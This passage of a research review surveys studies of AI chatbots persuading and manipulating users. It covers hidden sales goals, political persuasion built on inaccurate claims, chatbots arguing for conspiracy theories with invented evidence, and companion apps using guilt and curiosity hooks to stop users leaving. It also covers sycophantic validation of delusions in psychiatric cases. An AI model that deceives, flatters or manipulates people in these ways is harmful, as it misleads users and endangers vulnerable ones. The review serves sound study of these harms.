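The study's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large either way. Most participants found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Few volunteered that they had suspected an ulterior motive, especially among those who discussed emotional problems. The chatbot with the list of strategies mostly tried to please people, and used guilt in only 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems.

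The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that a chatbot with a hidden goal can cause harm even if the company gives it no list of manipulation tactics. They conclude more broadly that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. But the experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the goal, because the instructions also told the chatbot without the list to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The narrower finding agrees with Google DeepMind's public policy results.

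### Political persuasion and the number of claims

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In these, the chatbot argues openly for one side, so users can guess its aim more easily than that of a shop's chatbot. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. People rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

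The average set-up moved opinions 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Models told to focus on information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Akbulut and colleagues summarise similar findings from Lin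 and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

People can also use facts to persuade, but they type more slowly than AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI models moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 points after about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader matched the AI's average.

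The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in a few minutes, and perhaps not from any special skill at rhetoric.

### The cost in accuracy

Offering someone true and relevant reasons is rational persuasion, but the claims behind these results were not always true. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the set-ups they predicted would be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

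Being false did not seem to make claims more persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A company could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much persuasive power, but one that measured only persuasion might not notice the errors.

Its users might not notice either. In the contest with human experts, how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A person who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes cannot check many of them, even if she could evaluate each one with more time. Whether this counts as manipulation depends partly on whether the company cares if the claims are true.

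### Personalisation

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI models are more persuasive when they use personal information, as many people fear. They gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. They also trained models on such data. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

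Other results are less clear. Akbulut and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found AI-written messages significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In the book experiment, tailoring the recommendation to the reader was one of the better predictors of success, though the researchers did not vary it at random. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as personalisation. Every chatbot adapts to what the user writes, so the political experiments tested only what extra data and training add. They do not show that a chatbot would persuade as well if it ignored the user.

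### Actions and lasting effects

People can change their minds without acting on it, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

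The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that won the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised them by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and on behaviour, but with only 15 set-ups in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the petition, and won signatures mostly from those who already did. A campaign could therefore use such a chatbot to get its supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

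AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did. In the contest with human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who had tested human experts contacted their participants again, a median of 10 months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, four and a half months after the original one. A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from conversations of about 14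 minutes.

### Reducing and spreading belief in conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up with participants two months later. The result was encouraging because such beliefs are known for resisting evidence, but it did not settle whether the chatbot persuaded people because what it said was true.

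In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how many points belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Except where stated, the instructions allowed the chatbot to make things up.

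| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. In one conversation, a participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%. People who talked to the version of GPT-4o that promoted a theory also rated its arguments more highly than people who talked to the version that argued against it.

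Truth had some advantages. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it promoted one. After talking to a chatbot that argued against their theory, far fewer people said they would share a post supporting it, while chatbots that promoted theories had little effect on willingness to share. People may worry about their reputation when they post something, even if they half believe it.

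Companies can also increase the advantage that true claims have over false ones. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting theories by about two thirds but left its success in arguing against them almost unchanged. In 15% of conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote theories even when allowed to invent evidence, and people assigned to that version believed their theory 14 points less afterwards.

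A rule against false statements would not stop all of this persuasion. Even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out context, much as the shopping chatbot neglected the unsponsored books.

After the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims, belief fell below its starting level. But the researchers admitted the deception and had it corrected immediately, which a company with a hidden goal has no reason to do.

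### From paid participants to ordinary users

Almost all these people were paid volunteers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a political campaign would struggle to get voters to spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's arguments, and that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. This limits what we can learn about elections from the political experiments. Getting people's attention is less of an obstacle for a bank or a shop, because their customers come to the chatbot for advice.

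The stakes were also low. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than moving £10,000 of savings, and a buyer in an imaginary scenario loses nothing by choosing badly. People with more to lose would probably take longer and consult someone else. Some experiments also prevented simple checks. Google DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window during the study, and the book buyers were told not to search the web. Real customers can do both, although many will not.

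The experiments could understate the danger in other ways. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, and Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who may be easier to exploit. The human experts and the AI were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Google DeepMind did not test companionship or romance, where the user may already trust the chatbot.

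A shift in opinion that is still detectable months later is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, though some of this may have happened. The more serious limitation is that none of these experiments followed people who returned to the same steering chatbot week after week. Repeated use could weaken people's resistance to the chatbot or teach them to distrust it.

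## How human-like companions create attachment and use it

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements into questions. SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026) reports that his secretary, although she had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Companies design companion chatbots to simulate a continuing personal relationship, which ELIZA did not do, and some people talk to them for years. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters, including romantic partners, mentors and figures from fiction.

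### How the bond forms

A name and a persona encourage users to treat the program as a person, which people do readily. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that participants attributed mental states even to word puzzles. Those who most wanted company at the start attributed more human qualities to Replika, but lonelier participants did not.

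Memory also gives the relationship a history, because a chatbot that stores past conversations can ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went. It is there whenever the user wants to talk, while a friend is sometimes asleep or has troubles of their own. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, says in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) that children and older adults are especially prone to attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and compliant.

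The chatbot may also write that it missed the user or worries about them, and some chatbots claim to be sentient, as those in the delusion transcripts did. Such statements can make the user feel responsible for the chatbot. Finally, the chatbot describes an invented fear, and the user confides a real one in return. When people confide in each other, trust builds gradually because both take a risk, but with a chatbot only the user takes one.

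*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such behaviour causes attachment. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

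On scales from 0 to 100, people who used the warm versions felt about 10 points more understood than people who used the cold ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. A moderately warm model had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers also measured 100 leading models, and the typical one from 2025 was fairly close to that moderate level.

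Memory of earlier chats had little effect on attachment, although participants easily noticed when the model had it. Warm models seemed more personalised even without this memory, so friendliness may create some of the impression of being known.

Users' enjoyment and attachment also moved in different directions. In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the same month. By the end, 23% of all participants liked their model less but wanted it more. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern. They call it a sign of dependency, but it is based on people's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

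People do not always recognise their own attachment. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 of the 45 participants whose attachment scores had risen denied having formed an emotional bond. They gave reasons such as the AI's unnatural style and limited emotional intelligence.

### Replies to users who say goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so the companies behind them have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

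Five of the apps responded manipulatively in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, never did so, so a company can evidently build a companion that lets users leave without manipulating them.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Each participant said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. The table shows how common each tactic was among the apps' manipulative replies, and how long people in the experiment stayed after receiving it. The shares total more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

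| Reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
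| Restraining the user, for example by grabbing their arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". By making people curious, it kept them chatting about six times as long as a neutral farewell did, but it did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they politely repeated this or politely carried on, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

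These tactics do not depend on a bond. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. An attached user might find the guilt-based replies harder to resist, but the researchers did not test this. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and they stayed less than a minute and a half longer on average. This is mainly a process harm, though it could add up for someone who uses an app every day.

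The audit cannot show whether the companies intended any of this. On three of the apps, the replies came from popular characters, and a character who grabs the user's arm may be continuing a role-play. But companies have little commercial reason to remove the hint, the tactic that works best. When another 1,137 people read the replies, the clingy and coercive ones made them more inclined to give up the app, while the hint put them off no more than a neutral farewell did.

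Attachment may also lead people to reveal more about themselves. Kirk and colleagues' participants were fairly comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the model (68 out of 100 on average), and slightly more so with the warm ones. People who discussed emotional subjects became increasingly open compared with those who discussed politics. None of these experiments measured spending, but OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which shows that a company can charge for access to a chatbot that people miss.

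### Randomised trials of loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a trial for MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups differed in how people communicated with ChatGPT (by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally expressive voice) and in what they discussed (personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked).

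Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so these changes could have had another cause, such as the season. The differences between groups were small. People who used either of the two voices ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

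Even these differences are less certain than they look, because the researchers adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot. The expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and adjusting for something the assigned version changed partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more human-like said that it had helped their relationships more, but their social health scores did not support this. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

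In Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial, the warm models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over time. After a month, people who used warm models scored no better or worse than people who used cold ones on loneliness, social connection, anxiety, depression and general well-being. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics.

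Flattery from chatbots may affect how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with a representative American sample. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions, and nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. Most people who could choose a chatbot's style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

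In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Those who gave them up for 14 days became less lonely than the one-day group by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. They also saw people in person more often, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

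The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the trial, although only about 70% of participants were still responding. More people had dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%). The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for missing participants. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected to feel better without AI.

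This trial provides little evidence about companionship, because 84% of the participants mainly used ChatGPT for productivity. Some described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues when they could not ask a chatbot. AI can therefore replace contact with people even when the user feels no attachment to it. The Replika trial may have found no effect because adding 10 minutes of chat to someone's day displaces very little, while taking AI away from a regular user changes many small habits.

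### What heavy users have in common

In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even allowing for their starting scores. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. People chose whether to go beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness could have led them to use it more.

A longer study has the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used them more for companionship and shared more personal information with them. Those who were still heavily involved after a year spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

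Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that companions displace human contact. They adjusted for people's initial well-being, which rules out the simplest alternative, that unhappy people use companions more. But they measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Someone who had moved to a new city that year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), an earlier study of companion users, also linked heavier use to smaller social networks without establishing the cause. It found no direct link between session length and loneliness.

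The trial by Zhao and colleagues makes it more plausible that AI use displaces social contact, since giving up AI increased it. But the trial does not support a simple rule that more use does more harm, because people who used ChatGPT for longer each day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

### Benefits and the case for attachment

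Companions can also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In a six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. De Freitas, who led the goodbye study, has also found that companions reduce loneliness, largely by making people feel heard.

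Another person may still help more than a chatbot. The same work describes an experiment in which texting a randomly assigned student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The students had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can also introduce someone to other friends.

Many people who use a companion have no such alternative at the time. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, turned to AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there. Trials may underestimate the benefit for people like her, because they assign chatbots to participants who had not sought one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that choosing to use a chatbot matters.

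"Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," De Freitas says in Boles (2026), *Chatbot attachment issues*. He argues that it can give people a sense of security and make them more resilient. On this view, what matters is the attachment's effect on a person's life, and comfort is real even if the chatbot feels nothing. Kirk and colleagues' participants became more attached without becoming healthier or happier, which is a reason for caution. But they were members of the general public, and most had no particular need for a companion.

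De Freitas sees the main risk as coming from the company that makes the companion, because its decisions can hurt people who have become attached to the product. A human friend can also leave or change, but a company can alter thousands of companions overnight.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika's owner abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too, and some felt that a romantic partner had rejected them. De Freitas and his colleagues studied this change and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. They compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, analysing 54,861 posts in total.

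Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts expressing this loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "suicide". ChatGPT's users may have reacted less strongly because OpenAI had announced its change in advance, which Replika's owner had not, or because they were less likely than Replika's users to have come for intimacy.

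Reddit users are probably more involved with these apps than most people, and the words they use in posts are not clinical assessments. Kirk and colleagues' trial provides some evidence about ordinary users. Participants' sadness at parting from the model rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to it.

The same thing can happen when a government intervenes. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services in 2026 to comply with new Chinese rules. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. According to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), she cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users uploaded their chat histories to different apps to try to recreate their companions. A rule meant to prevent emotional harm can therefore cause some in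 people who are already attached.

Giving users time to say goodbye might help. Kirk and colleagues offered participants the chance at the end of the month, and 44% took it, although it meant staying longer. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

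## How common the harms are, and how far AI causes them

Most of what the public knows about chatbot harm comes from individual stories, many of them about people who lost touch with reality during long conversations.

### Three cases

In 2025 Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, came to believe that he was living in a simulated world. The New York Times examined his conversations and reported that ChatGPT had encouraged the belief, told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, and advised him to see less of other people. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a man who appears to be Torres as having no history of mental illness. The conversations are on record, but the account of his medical history relies on what he and his mother told the newspaper.

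That spring Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. It began with a question he asked ChatGPT about pi, prompted by his son. Brooks had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but he became anxious and paranoid, and he slept and ate badly. In the transcript, which he gave to The New York Times, he repeatedly asks ChatGPT whether the discovery is real, and it assures him that it is. He gave up the belief after Google's Gemini told him it was almost certainly false.

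In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut. He had posted videos of his chats with ChatGPT, in which it endorsed his fear that people, including his mother, were plotting against him. His problems with alcohol and his mental health had begun years earlier. Adams's estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT drove him to kill her, but the posted chats alone cannot establish that.

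In each case we know some of what the chatbot wrote, but not what the man would have done without it. We also can't tell from three cases how often such things happen.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. One model discarded those with nothing relevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion, each on a scale from none to severe.

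| Level | Reality | Value judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude lets a minor factual error pass | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user asks for direction on small decisions |
| Moderate | Claude endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions |
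| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

These ratings measure only the *potential* for distortion. A person who asks Claude whether to leave her husband and gets a firm yes may ignore the answer, or may already have decided to leave. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who has great power over what patients believe and do but may use it entirely in their interest. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript whether distortion had occurred, so they looked for signs of it, such as a user who reports acting on a false belief or regrets following Claude's advice. They looked only in conversations with moderate or severe potential.

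Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for value judgement distortion and for action distortion was rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers found no signs of actual value judgement distortion. Some of the actual cases may have come from the larger number of conversations with moderate potential, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of conversations with severe potential that ended in a false belief.

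Small percentages can still mean many conversations. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, the 0.076% in the severe category would amount to 76,000 a day, and 48,000 would show signs of actual reality distortion. Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million as a cautious round number. The estimates apply to other companies' chatbots only if those chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users. The 76,000 figure is not a count of psychotic episodes, since the severe category also covers invented information.

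The true figures could be higher or lower. Users who regret sending a message will often not return to tell Claude, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they regard their figures for actual distortion as probable minimums. But the rating model also made mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that includes any moderate conversations it rated as severe. Because severe conversations are so rare, a few such errors could considerably inflate the count of them.

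### Regretted messages and high ratings

The risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% for both health and society. The share was less than 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The 8% is much higher than the 0.076% partly because it includes moderate cases and all three distortions.

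In conversations about relationships, Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side of the story, and told the user to leave. It also wrote complete messages for users to send and said when to send them. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. These are clear examples of action distortion, because the users said the words did not express what they felt.

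People who had adopted a false belief rarely expressed regret. In another group of about 50, users came to believe in things like coordinated surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

The same difference shows up in users' ratings, which tended to be higher for conversations with potential for distortion. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, ratings were higher even when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values. A company that relies on ratings may therefore miss false beliefs, such as the imaginary surveillance, even if it learns about actions such as sending the bad breakup message.

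In this rated sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise came soon after the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Users may also have had fewer technical failures to complain about and so rated fewer technical conversations, leaving a larger share of personal ones in the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

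### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how many users show signs of a crisis. The table gives these figures and the number of people each would represent among 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
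| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. They also cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because they are shares of weekly users and Anthropic's are shares of conversations. Above all, they measure the state people were in, not ChatGPT's effect on them. Someone who was already suicidal and asked it for help counts the same as someone whose despair deepened while talking to it.

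OpenAI warns that its figures could change substantially as its methods improve, because rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 100 people in a million have a condition, and a test detects all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand healthy people. It will flag about 1,100 people, of whom about 1,000 are healthy. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing real crises, and does not say how many its estimates include.

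The company also estimated that, after its latest update, GPT-5 gave 65% fewer replies that broke company guidelines on psychosis, mania and similar conditions. In difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77% of cases, so experts do not fully agree on what counts as a good reply.

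### What psychiatric records show

Hospital records come closer to measuring illness, because a clinician has examined the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. His team searched records from September 2022 to June 2025 for 53,974 patients in one Danish region, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The terms appeared in 181 of more than 10 million notes, and those 181 notes concerned 126 patients.

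Two researchers judged that the notes on 38 of those patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of everyone in the search but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and probably wrote about them mostly when something had gone wrong. Østergaard believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", but says it does not prove a direct causal link.

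Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder whose records included notes about AI. For 28 of them, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to look up recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

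The first group amounts to 0.013% of all the mental health patients. Its share of the patients with psychosis must be higher, but Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt do not report how many patients had psychosis. They say their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, which is hard to accept because OpenAI counted ChatGPT's users in a week, whether or not they had a diagnosis, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years.

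The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, meaning that it made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas. They classed it as the object of the delusion in six cases, and as a catalyst, which brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy, in only three. The remaining case fitted none of their categories.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. The difference may also arise because clinicians ask more about recent habits when someone becomes psychotic for the first time. And 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication in the past, so a first psychotic episode does not imply earlier good health.

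Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But 57% of the study period came after that release, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so most of the cases would probably have fallen in those months whichever model was available.

### Individual patients

Case reports give far more detail about single patients. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could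 talk to her brother.

Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion. But Ms A also had depression and anxiety, was taking a prescription stimulant, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. She recovered in hospital while taking antipsychotic medication and no stimulant. The delusion returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, gone back to ChatGPT and again lost sleep. This time the chatbot had given it little encouragement. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say which of them caused her recovery or her relapse.

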